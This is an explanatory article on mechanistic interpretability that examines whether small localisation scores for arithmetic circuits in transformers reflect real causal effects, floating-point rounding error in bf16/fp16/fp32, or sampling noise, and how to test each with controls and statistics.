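# Whether localisation scores in transformer arithmetic reflect causal effects or noise

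## What a localisation score measures and what makes it small

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Given some text, it computes a score for every token (a word, a word fragment or a number) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study which computations inside the network produce those scores. Arithmetic suits this work because each problem has a single right answer and a short script can generate thousands of problems.

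Studies of this kind usually begin by computing a localisation score for each component of the network, a number that should show how much the component contributes to the answer. A component can be an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a connection between them. Typically a few components score high and the rest score low. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found that very few attention heads mattered much for arithmetic in Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a score of 0.05 may reflect a real contribution or may come from the way the computer stores numbers.

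### From "226 - 68 =" to an answer

Nikankin and colleagues use the prompt "226 - 68 =" as their running example. Llama3-8B has a separate token for each whole number up to 1,000, so the prompt is four tokens long and the answer, 158, is a single token.

The model starts by looking up a vector for each of the four tokens. Each vector begins a residual stream, the running vector at a token position to which every component adds its output. If $x^{l}$ is the stream at one position after layer $l$, then

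$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \sum_{h} a^{l,h} + m^{l}$$

where $a^{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ in that layer and $m^{l}$ is the output of its MLP layer. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes the weighted sum of their streams, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the current stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates.

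After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the "=" position, rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives the logits, a raw score for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information from the operands and the operator to the "=" position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the network write the answer there. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the answer from the residual stream, and these succeeded only at the "=" position, from layer 16 onwards. For example, neuron 12439 in the layer 24 MLP activates strongly on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the tokens in that range.

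Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. Researchers therefore tend to use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. A natural wrong token here is 38, the answer to the contrast prompt "21 + 17 =". $LD(x)$ denotes the logit of 158 minus the logit of 38 on prompt $x$. The model assigns 158 a higher probability than 38 whenever $LD(x)$ is positive, and the odds of 158 against 38 are $e^{LD(x)}$.

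### Reading, removing and swapping a component's output

Because the final stream is a sum, the logit difference splits into one term per component. Direct logit attribution is that term. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, it is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = f^{c}(x)\cdot\left(u_{158} - u_{38}\right)$$

where $f^{c}(x)$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position and $u_{158}$ and $u_{38}$ are the two columns of the unembedding matrix. One ordinary run of the model is enough to compute it for every component, and nobody intervenes on anything.

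Direct logit attribution covers only what a component adds to the answer directly. A head that copies the 68 to the last position need not write anything that resembles 158, so its score can be close to zero even though the later MLP layers would lack an operand without it. The split between components is also approximate, because the final normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, which depends on every component. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a paper on text retrieval whose algebra applies to any task, derives the direct score by treating the normalisation as linear around the final stream and then dropping its derivative from the formula. A milder approximation fixes the scale at its value in the run, which makes the normalisation an affine map, as Ferrando and colleagues note.

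Ablation does intervene. The researcher runs the prompt again, overwrites the component's output with an uninformative value $\tilde{h}$ (zero, say, or an average over many prompts), and lets the rest of the network compute from there:

$$\mathrm{Ablation}(c) = LD(x) - LD\big(x \mid do(f^{c}(x) = \tilde{h})\big)$$

The symbol $do$ marks a value that the experimenter has forced. A positive score means the component was helping. The score also includes indirect effects, such as the loss of a copied operand, because all later layers work from the altered stream.

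Activation patching uses the same formula with a different replacement, the output that the component had on another prompt $x'$:

$$\mathrm{Patch}(c) = LD(x) - LD\big(x \mid do(f^{c}(x) = f^{c}(x'))\big)$$

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) treats ablation and patching as two cases of one causal effect. The two methods can still give different results for the same component, because patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. For example, the answers to "226 - 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" are both numbers. A component that promotes numbers in general would write much the same vector in both runs, so swapping one vector for the other would change little, but ablating the component could wreck the answer. Both methods require a fresh run for every component, so some studies instead use attribution patching, which estimates the patching score from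 gradients.

Patching can go in two directions. The formula above describes noising, in which the researcher puts an activation from the contrast prompt into the run on the original prompt and checks whether the model can still produce the original answer without the activation it replaced. Nikankin and colleagues patched in this direction. In denoising, the researcher puts one activation from the original prompt, "226 - 68 =", into the run on the contrast prompt and checks whether that activation is enough to restore the answer 158.

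Noising and denoising can each give a score of zero to a component that has a real role in the circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with toy circuits in which component C feeds the output and depends on A and B. If C works only when both A and B do, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If C works when either A or B does, noising A changes nothing because B still supplies what C needs, but denoising A alone restores the answer.

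Denoising can also make a component seem responsible for computation done in earlier layers. The patched activation comes from a clean run, so it already includes the effects of every earlier layer. Patching a late MLP layer may therefore restore the answer 158 mainly because that layer's inputs were correct in the clean run.

### How the size depends on the units

Suppose that removing some component lowers the logit difference by 0.05, and that 158 and 38 are the only serious candidates. The probability of 158 is then

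$$P(158) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-LD}}$$

If the difference was 6 before the removal, the probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9974, a change of about 0.0001. If it was 0.1, the probability falls from 0.525 to about 0.5125, a change of about 0.012. The removal lowers the difference by 0.05 both times, but the probability changes about a hundred times more in the second case. Neither removal changes the chosen token. If the difference had been 0.04, the same removal would have lowered it to -0.01 and the model would have answered 38, even though the probability would have changed by almost the same amount as in the second case.

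A table of localisation scores can rank the same components differently depending on the unit. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components act by addition. A component that always writes the same vector changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the others are doing, whereas an extra 2 logits can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is cruder still, because when many components each contribute a little, only the one that carries the total over the threshold may appear to matter.

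They also point out a weakness of the logit difference. In a denoising run, the wrong answer starts with a high logit. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately lowers that logit, so the logit difference rises as though the component had helped. Looking at the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

A score measured in probability can also be small because the probability is already close to zero and can't fall much further. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example from a task other than arithmetic, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right name. Zhang and Nanda looked for a head that earlier work had shown to hinder the task. In the corrupted run, which uses the contrast prompt, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than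 0.03. The head's score was -0.022, within their cut-off of two standard deviations, so they missed it. They did find the head when they measured the logit difference instead.

### Dividing by the gap

Raw logit effects are awkward to compare across models, because one model may separate right from wrong by 12 logits and another by 3. Zhang and Nanda therefore divide. In a denoising experiment with a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run, their score is

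$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it restores the full difference. Faithfulness, a measure for whole sets of components, usually has the same form, with the gap between the intact model and a fully ablated one underneath.

A normalised score can be misleading when its denominator is small. Restoring 0.05 logits of a 12-logit gap gives a score of 0.004, but restoring 0.05 logits of a 0.1-logit gap gives 0.5, which most readers would take for a major component. Any rounding error or sampling noise in the numerator grows by the same factor. A small gap on a single prompt can also distort an average. If a component restores 0.05 logits on each of 100 prompts, and the gap is 10 on 99 of them and 0.1 on the last, the average normalised score is about 0.01, and half of that comes from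 the last prompt. Dividing the average effect by the average gap gives 0.005.

This has happened in published arithmetic work, with a slightly different denominator. In 2023, Alessandro Stolfo, Yonatan Belinkov and Mrinmaya Sachan devised a score that divides the change in the correct answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run, then averages the result with a matching term for the wrong answer. When Zhang and Nanda applied it to addition, subtraction and multiplication in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they reproduced a very sharp peak at certain MLP layers. Most of the sharpness came from the first term. Replacing the operands leaves the original answer with almost no probability, so the score divides by a number close to zero. A patch that raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 gives a value of 9 for that term, although the model still almost never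 gives the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues use a version of this score adapted to noising. It is also computed from probabilities, so the same caution applies to the heights of their peaks. The evidence that the peaks exist is stronger, because the team then tested the selected components as a set, using a measure based on logits.

### Four reasons for a small score

An ablation score of 0.05 logits, averaged over 100 prompts, could be rounding error. Language models commonly run in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps two or three significant digits, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Repeating the run and recomputing it at higher precision shows how much the score changes. A score below that level, called the rounding floor, gives no evidence about the component.

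The score could also be due to chance in which prompts were sampled. If the component's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, as large as the score. Higher numerical precision doesn't reduce this error, and running the same 100 prompts again repeats it. Testing for it takes a fresh sample of prompts and a null distribution of the scores that randomly chosen components get from the same procedure.

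A third possibility is that the effect is real but too weak to change any answer. If Nikankin and colleagues are right about Llama3-8B, most single neurons should have effects like this. On their account, the model answers 158 because many neurons like the one in layer 24 each raise that answer's logit slightly, and the increases add up. Such an effect keeps its sign and rough size at higher precision and on new prompts, but removing the neuron changes few or no answers. Measuring both the logit effect and the number of changed answers identifies this case.

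The last possibility is redundancy, where another component supplies what the removed one supplied, as in the circuit where either A or B was enough. Joint ablation tests for this by showing how far the effect of removing both components exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Suppose removing either A or B alone causes a drop of 0.05 logits. If removing both causes a drop of 0.1, they are two weak, independent contributors, but if the drop is 3, each was making up for the other's removal. The four explanations can overlap, since a redundant head's remaining effect may be smaller than the sampling error.

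### Large scores that removal does not bear out

Conversely, an intervention can fail to change a decision that is well localised. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied longer calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then carries on correctly. They replayed five models' solutions to determinant and integration-by-parts problems, and used direct logit attribution to find the layers that favoured the written sign over its opposite. In all five models, these were mostly late MLP layers. They then subtracted a single "sign direction" from the residual stream. On the integration problems, this flipped 13 of 14 held-out wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B. The same intervention flipped almost none in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model whose decision was at least as well localised.

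They attribute this to redundancy, with about 15 layers of Phi-4 writing the sign, and to the size of the model's margins, which have a median of 17.8 logits. The margin alone explains much of this. The layer they single out in Phi-4 contributed on average between 1.6 and 3.9 logits towards a written plus sign, excluding one group with very few cases. Those scores are large, but subtracting 4 logits from a lead of 17 does not change the sign. Subtracting a direction is a different operation from removing a layer, so the result applies to ablation only by analogy.

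Cancellation has the same outcome in a different way. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a score is based only on the size of an activation, a later layer may cancel the feature in question. Agarwal and colleagues found something close to an example in Qwen-2.5-72B. Two layers push towards a minus sign even in solutions where the model correctly writes a plus, and a layer between them pushes hard the other way.

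### Three questions in one phrase

In a paper, "causally meaningful" can mean that a component's effect differs from zero, is specific to arithmetic, or matters for the answer, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A nonzero effect is weak evidence that a component matters to the task. Every component writes into the same residual stream, so with enough prompts and precision, most will show some effect on some logit difference. Agarwal and colleagues made it a rule to compare every effect with matched random and negative controls rather than with zero.

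Even a very large effect needs those controls to show that it is specific. An appendix to *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating one attention head cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 60.4% to 2.6%. The equivalent ablation in a second model cut accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. These drops alone are not enough to identify a reasoning head. The experimenters also ablated three random early-layer heads in the second model, and one of those ablations lowered accuracy by 45 points. They rightly drew no conclusion, because three random heads are too few to estimate a distribution and they had not established whether the models had lost the ability to reason or only the ability to write a readable answer.

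Whether an effect changes the answer depends as much on the logit difference as on the component. A steady 0.05-logit effect specific to arithmetic would satisfy the first two claims, but removing the component would change only answers whose logit difference was below 0.05. The choice of prompts also affects how many answers change. Nikankin and colleagues, like many others, keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. Accuracy then starts at 100% and can only fall, so any answer changed by a random disturbance counts as harm. A drop of one or two points therefore means little unless it is compared with the drop from removing random components of the same kind.

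## Rounding error in the scores

A GPU stores every number in a fixed number of bits, so it has to round almost every result it computes. Some localisation scores are so small that this rounding could have produced them. How small a score must be for this to be possible depends mainly on the number format.

### The spacing of floating-point numbers

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent picks out an interval between two powers of two, and the mantissa divides that interval into equal steps. With $p$ mantissa bits there are $2^p$ steps, so the spacing between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ is

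$$\frac{2^{e}}{2^{p}} = 2^{e-p}$$

The bf16 format, a common choice for running language models, has 7 mantissa bits. Between 16 and 32, where the exponent is $e = 4$, consecutive bf16 values are $2^{-3} = 0.125$ apart. A logit of 21.3 therefore rounds to 21.25, which is closer than the next value up, 21.375.

The fp16 format also uses 16 bits but gives three more of them to the mantissa, which makes its steps eight times finer. However, its range is smaller, and some models exceed it. When Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran Google's Gemma-3-4B in fp16, the activations overflowed and every logit came out as "not a number". The fp32 format uses 32 bits and avoids both problems, but it needs twice the memory.

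| Format | Mantissa bits | Step between 8 and 16 | Step between 16 and 32 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 | 65,504 |
| fp32 | 23 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000019 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Converting the finished logits to fp32 does not restore the lost digits. The model also rounds at every layer before the logits, so a logit can be wrong by more than one step.

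### Subtracting two nearly equal runs

Suppose that in exact arithmetic the token 158 has a logit of 21.32 on the prompt "226 - 68 =", and removing an attention head lowers it to 21.28. The true effect is 0.04. In bf16 the two logits round to 21.375 and 21.25, so the measured effect is 0.125. If the exact values were 21.30 and 21.26, both would round to 21.25 and the measured effect would be zero.

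Each stored logit is within 0.3% of the exact one, but the measured effect is either three times too large or missing. The subtraction adds no error here, but it cancels nearly all of each logit, which the two runs share, and leaves the small true effect mixed with rounding errors of a similar size.

An ablation score based on the logit difference uses four logits, those of 158 and 38 in each of two runs. If all four lie between 16 and 32, the final rounding alone can shift the score by up to 0.25. Testing whether two components back each other up takes four runs and eight logits, which doubles the possible error to 0.5.

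### A mean effect of 0.01 over 200 prompts

Suppose a paper reports a mean effect of 0.01 logits over 200 prompts, and the difference on each prompt is a multiple of 0.125. No individual prompt can show an effect of 0.01. The differences add up to 2 logits, or 16 steps of 0.125, and very different sets of results have that sum. The logit could fall by one step on 16 prompts and stay the same on the other 184, or it could fall by one step on 58 prompts, rise by one step on 42 and stay the same on 100.

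A real effect of 0.01 would produce the 16-prompt pattern under two conditions: the removal lowers every exact logit by 0.01, and the exact logits are spread evenly between the representable values. A shift of 0.01 then takes a logit across a rounding boundary with probability $0.01/0.125 = 0.08$, which means about 16 prompts in 200. For any true effect $\delta$ smaller than the step $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{round}(x) - \mathrm{round}(x-\delta)\big] = \frac{\delta}{s}\cdot s = \delta$$

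so the average is correct even though every single measurement is wrong. If rounding alone had moved those 16 logits, with up and down equally likely, the chance of all 16 going the same way would be about 1 in 33,000.

The other pattern is much weaker evidence. Its differences have a standard deviation of about 0.088, so with 200 prompts the standard error of the mean is $0.088/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.006$. A mean of 0.01 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. With 20,000 prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.0006, small enough to distinguish a mean of 0.01 from zero.

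Averaging over prompts does not remove rounding error that has the same sign on most of them. In mean ablation, for example, storing the average vector in bf16 rounds it once, and the same error then enters every ablated run. If that error lowers the logit difference by about 0.01 each time, the mean over 200,000 prompts will include it just as the mean over 200 does. Prompts that are too alike cause a related problem, because their logits may all lie at the same point between two representable values, so that a small effect changes either all of the rounded logits or none of them.

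Averaging also fails to remove rounding error from scores that use absolute values. Errors of +0.125 and -0.125 cancel in an ordinary mean, but in a mean of absolute values each counts as an effect of 0.125.

Rerunning the same prompts does not average out the rounding error. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026), which emulates low precision in a small GPT-2 model, splits each logit's error into a fixed drift and a random fluctuation. The random part is zero under the usual rule of rounding to the nearest number. It appears only under stochastic rounding, which chooses randomly between the two neighbouring numbers.

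### Noise from the batch

Researchers usually run many prompts together as a batch. In exact arithmetic the other prompts would make no difference, but floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. For example, adding 16 + 0.05 + 0.05 from left to right, rounding to bf16 after each step, gives 16, because each 0.05 is less than half the gap between 16 and the next bf16 number. Adding the two small terms first gives 16.125. GPU libraries choose the order according to the shape of the matrices, so a prompt's logits can change with the size of its batch. This noise affects an ablation score whenever the intact and ablated runs use different batch shapes.

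In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured rounding error on ordinary text. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on each sequence alone and then in a batch of 32, and recorded how the gap between the two highest logits changed at 32,640 positions.

| Format | Smallest nonzero change | Standard deviation | 99.9th percentile | Positions where the top token changed |
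|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |
| fp16 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 0.047 | 45 |
| fp32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the scaling with format as exact. That is true of the smallest change, which equals the spacing of the format, so it is 8 times larger in bf16 than in fp16 and 8,192 times larger in fp16 than in fp32. The standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 7.9 from bf16 to fp16, but only by a factor of about 870 from fp16 to fp32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty explain that in the 16-bit formats much of the underlying error is smaller than one step and rounds away, so about half the changes were exactly zero. The steps of fp32 are fine enough to show the error that builds up over many additions.

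If arithmetic prompts had the same noise, and errors on different prompts were independent, a mean over 200 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.006 in bf16, 0.0007 in fp16 and less than 0.000001 in fp32. The mean effect of 0.01 would be doubtful in bf16 but clear in fp16 and fp32. In bf16, a mean of absolute changes would be at least 0.03 even with no intervention on any component, because half the changes were nonzero and each of those was at least 0.0625.

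Khatri measured the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on film reviews, text messages and general-knowledge questions, in batches of 4, 8 and 16. In Gemma, changing only the batch size in bf16 moved the residual stream by a median of 0.49% of its length. Changing the format from fp32 to bf16 at a fixed batch size moved it by 0.44%. Two bf16 runs at different batch sizes can therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from fp32. The other two models showed the same pattern, but their fp32 runs needed a different GPU, so only the Gemma comparison isolates the effect of the format. For Llama and Qwen, the batch effect was about eight times smaller in fp16 than in bf16.

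The same measurements suggest that batch noise mostly averages out. If larger batches pushed activations steadily in one direction, the distance between batch sizes 4 and 16 would be close to the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. Khatri found instead that all three distances were about equal in every bf16 and fp16 comparison, as expected if the noise at each batch size is independent. But this test cannot detect an error that all three batch sizes share, because it cancels in every distance.

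Batch size also changed what the models wrote. In bf16, it altered the first generated token for 2.1% of the texts, and a quarter of the pairs had diverged by the twentieth token. In fp32, no pair diverged. This matters for arithmetic when a model writes a long answer digit by digit, because two runs that differ in an early digit predict the later digits from different text. Giving both runs the same earlier digits avoids the problem.

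The largest shifts come from Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Factorized Context Attention*, tested Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions about novels. Processing the passages eight at a time instead of one at a time shifted the option scores by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75. It also changed five or six of the 225 answers, depending on the method used to read out the answer. The changes went in both directions, so the number of correct answers moved by at most three. These scores pool readings from many long passages of different lengths, so the rounding error may well be smaller for a batch of four-token subtraction problems.

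### Internal differences and gradients

A score computed inside the network can be mostly rounding error and still look orderly. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied merged models, which add the weight changes from two fine-tuned models to a common base. To find what a layer produced only because the two changes were combined, Zhu took the layer's output in the merged model, subtracted its outputs with each change alone, and added back its output in the base model. A test for interaction between two ablated components has the same form.

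In bf16, the size of this term was between 0.0101 and 0.0116 in all twelve main conditions, whether the two tasks conflicted strongly or hardly at all. Recomputing it in fp32 from the same inputs reduced it to between 14% and 23% of the bf16 value, and the new vectors pointed in directions almost unrelated to those of the bf16 vectors. Zhu concludes that 75–90% of the original measurement was round-off, and that it was so uniform because rounding does not depend on the task. The errors could not cancel in the score because it is the length of a vector.

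Zhu adds that differences between conditions are preserved because the same floor is present in both, which is a reason to run arithmetic prompts and their controls with the same length, format and batch shape. Ratios are not preserved in the same way, as the two pairs of tasks differed by a factor of at most 1.15 in bf16 but 1.8 to 1.9 in fp32.

Attribution patching has the further problem that it depends on gradients, and the backward pass can amplify small errors in the forward pass. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) compared bf16 and fp32 gradients while fine-tuning Google's Gemma-4 models, mainly on prompts with CT scans. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the median was at least 0.98 throughout the upper half of the network but about 0.02 in the lowest third.

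Similarity depended on the prompt as well as the layer. In the lowest 12 layers, the median similarity was -0.13 for text prompts of about 2,260 tokens and 0.48 for those of about 730 tokens. It was around 0.7 for prompts of 200 to 350 tokens, although 3 of 25 fell below 0.1. For another model, Qwen3.8-27B, similarity stayed between 0.67 and 0.93 on the CT prompts.

Most of these are gradients for small weight matrices added during fine-tuning, whereas attribution patching uses gradients for activations. Lee also checked activation gradients on image prompts and found the same collapse, from 0.96 at layer 21 to 0.2 at layer 17. Arithmetic prompts are usually much shorter than any of Lee's, so the rounding error is probably smaller, but gradient-based scores for early layers are still worth checking in fp32 before anyone interprets them.

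### Measuring the floor

Repeating a run does not give an estimate of the rounding floor, because the repeat uses the same operations in the same order and so makes the same rounding errors. When Eltahir and colleagues repeated a batched run on 11 questions, every score came out exactly the same. *Finite Interaction Lens* (Fujisawa, 2026), a study of interactions between edits to an image, makes the point that a repeatable result can still be systematically wrong, citing earlier work by Yash Baligar on activation patching.

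A better check is to recompute the scores in fp32. Converting bf16 weights to fp32 is exact, so any change in a score comes from the arithmetic. Zhu also switched off TF32, a mode in which some NVIDIA GPUs round the inputs of fp32 multiplications to 10 mantissa bits. If the 0.01 effect drops to 0.001 in fp32, rounding created most of it, whereas an effect that stays near 0.01 was not created by rounding.

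Rounding in fp32 also limits precision, and Lee tested whether this mattered by multiplying every activation by $1 + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The gradients were almost unchanged at $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, roughly eight times the relative step of fp32, but most changed substantially at $\sigma = 10^{-4}$. A researcher can run the same test on a localisation score and trust fp32 as a reference if the score is stable under noise somewhat larger than fp32's rounding error.

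It also helps to vary the batch shape, and one alternative is not enough. For sequences of 384 tokens in bf16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8 and 16 changed the logit gap at about 54% of positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. At 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect, so testing only that length would have missed the noise.

The remaining check is an intervention that should change nothing, such as overwriting a head's output with its own output from the same prompt. If the number format and batch shape are also the same, this mainly tests the code, and any nonzero score suggests a bug or an unintended conversion. The test is more useful if the saved output comes from a run with a different batch shape. The score would still be zero in exact arithmetic, but the rounding errors now differ, so repeating the test over many prompts gives a distribution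 of scores due to rounding alone.

Zhu estimated a floor for each layer by shifting the stored activations by half a rounding step and calculating how much the final difference would change. Zhu treated any layer that scored below its floor as uninterpretable. These checks showed that one bf16 estimate was pure noise before any conclusion depended on it.

Rounding matters less for the ranking of large scores. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true size, the top component stays first whenever it leads the next by more than $2\varepsilon$. Fujisawa used this condition to explain why even plain bf16 multiplication in one layer gave the same strongest interaction as fp32 in all 80 comparisons. Scores near the floor have no such guarantee, so rounding can change their order.

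### Arithmetic scores above and near the floor

These studies used reviews, novels, merged models and images, and none measured an arithmetic circuit, so their numbers are only a rough guide to the noise floor in an arithmetic study.

Several published effects are far too large for rounding to explain. The average contribution of the Phi-4 layer that Agarwal and colleagues singled out is between 13 and 31 rounding steps of 0.125. Direct logit attribution also avoids subtracting nearly equal outputs from two runs. Ablating a single head nearly wiped out one model's accuracy on GSM8K, which is also too large an effect to be rounding error, whatever the head's function.

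Rounding does not explain the sharp MLP peak in GPT-J. Raising a very unlikely answer's logit by one bf16 step multiplies its probability by $e^{0.125} \approx 1.13$, which adds only 0.13 to the score's first term. For that term to reach 9, the logit would have to rise by about 2.3.

The effects of single neurons, like those that Nikankin and colleagues describe in Llama3-8B, are much closer in size to rounding error. For logits between 16 and 32, a neuron's contribution of 0.05 logits would be less than half a step in bf16, but about three steps in fp16 and many thousands in fp32. Accuracy drops of one or two points on a few hundred problems are also close to what rounding can produce, since Eltahir and colleagues found that changing the batch shape alone changed the result by up to three questions in 229. A reader can judge scores this small only if the paper gives the number format and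 the batch sizes of the runs it compares.

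## Sampling noise and comparison with random components

Recomputing a score in fp32 removes almost all of its rounding error, but the score still depends on which prompts the researcher used. It may also be large only because the researcher picked the highest of a thousand scores, or because any disturbance of that size in that layer would do the same damage.

### The standard error of a mean effect

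Suppose a researcher ablates one head on $n$ prompts and records the ablation score $d_i$ on each. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.05 logits in the earlier example with $s = 0.5$ and 100 prompts. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, so a mean effect of 0.05 logits has an interval from about -0.05 to 0.15. Halving the interval requires four times as many prompts.

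This calculation assumes that the intact and ablated models ran on the same prompts. Logit differences vary between problems for reasons unrelated to the head. If their standard deviation is 3 logits, comparing the intact model on 100 problems with the ablated model on 100 other problems gives a standard error of $\sqrt{9/100 + 9/100} \approx 0.42$, more than eight times the standard error with the same prompts.

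A paired bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher draws a resample of 100 prompts from the original 100 with replacement, keeping each prompt's intact and ablated results together, and computes the mean. After a few thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the means forms the interval. This also works for normalised scores if the numerator and denominator come from the same resample.

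Both methods need independent prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) studies how the counts of two symbols in a prompt affect a model's choice between two words. Three of its four symbol orderings allowed only one distinct pair of prompts, so the paper gives no sampling interval for those three, however many times the pair was run. Arithmetic studies can have a milder form of this problem. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses six wordings for each pair of operands. A head probably responds similarly to all six wordings of 13 + 25, so a bootstrap should resample pairs of operands and keep each pair's wordings together.

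There are only 8,100 additions of two two-digit numbers, so a researcher can run all of them and measure the mean effect without sampling error. That mean may not hold for three-digit numbers or for another model.

### The largest of 1,024 useless heads

Llama3-8B has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). Suppose that none of them has any effect, that each head's measured effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across prompts, and that the errors are independent and normal. With 100 prompts, each head's mean then has a standard error of 0.05 logits, and about 51 heads have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

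The largest of 1,024 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.25. The top head therefore averages

$$3.25 \times 0.05 \approx 0.16 \text{ logits}$$

even though it does nothing. An interval that ignores the other 1,023 heads would run from about 0.06 to 0.26, and the head would look like a discovery.

A held-out set removes this bias. The researcher picks the top head on one set of 100 prompts and measures it again on another 100. The new prompts did not influence the choice, so a head with no effect averages zero on them. The second measurement also corrects inflated scores for heads that do have an effect. If ten heads each have a true effect of 0.3, the highest of their ten measured scores averages 0.38, because the top-scoring head tends to be one with a positive measurement error. Its score on the new prompts averages 0.3.

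The alternative is to raise the threshold with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by 1,024. A head must then score about 4.06 standard errors from zero, or 0.20 logits, so a head with no true effect that ranks first by chance at 0.16 does not pass. Holm's procedure applies the same threshold to the strongest result and slightly looser ones to the results after it. Neither correction shrinks the estimates, so a head that just passes with 0.21 probably has a smaller true effect.

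Li and colleagues prove a bound that holds even when the errors of different heads are correlated. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no head's error exceeds

$$\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2H/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $\nu$ measures the spread of the scores across prompts. For normal errors, $\nu$ is the standard deviation. With 1,024 heads, 100 prompts, $\nu = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.23 logits. They prove it for direct attribution scores, but the reasoning applies to any average with errors of this kind.

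Ranking the heads takes more data than detecting one. The bound guarantees the right top ten only if the scores of the tenth and eleventh heads differ by more than twice the largest error, or 0.46 logits in this example. Guaranteeing the order of two heads whose scores differ by 0.05 logits would take about 8,500 prompts. Most studies do not need a guarantee this strict, but a ranking from 100 prompts is clearly unreliable among heads with small scores.

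### How much a circuit changes between samples

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for edges, the connections between components, in GPT-2 small. None of their tasks was arithmetic, and the closest was Greater-Than, in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. They patched every edge separately on every prompt and compared these exact effects with the results of edge attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean for the exact effects and often more than the mean for the estimates.

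Méloux and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates add a lot of noise to effects that already vary, and that any single edge has a low signal-to-noise ratio. That is true on one prompt, but averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error over 100 prompts is 10% of the mean. The doubtful head from the start of this section, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, is ten times noisier relative to its mean.

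A circuit is less stable than the average scores used to build it, because edges are selected by a cut-off and a small change in an edge's score can add it to the circuit or remove it. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit in each. They used EAP-IG, a more accurate gradient method that averages gradients at several points between the two prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 over three tasks and three models. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

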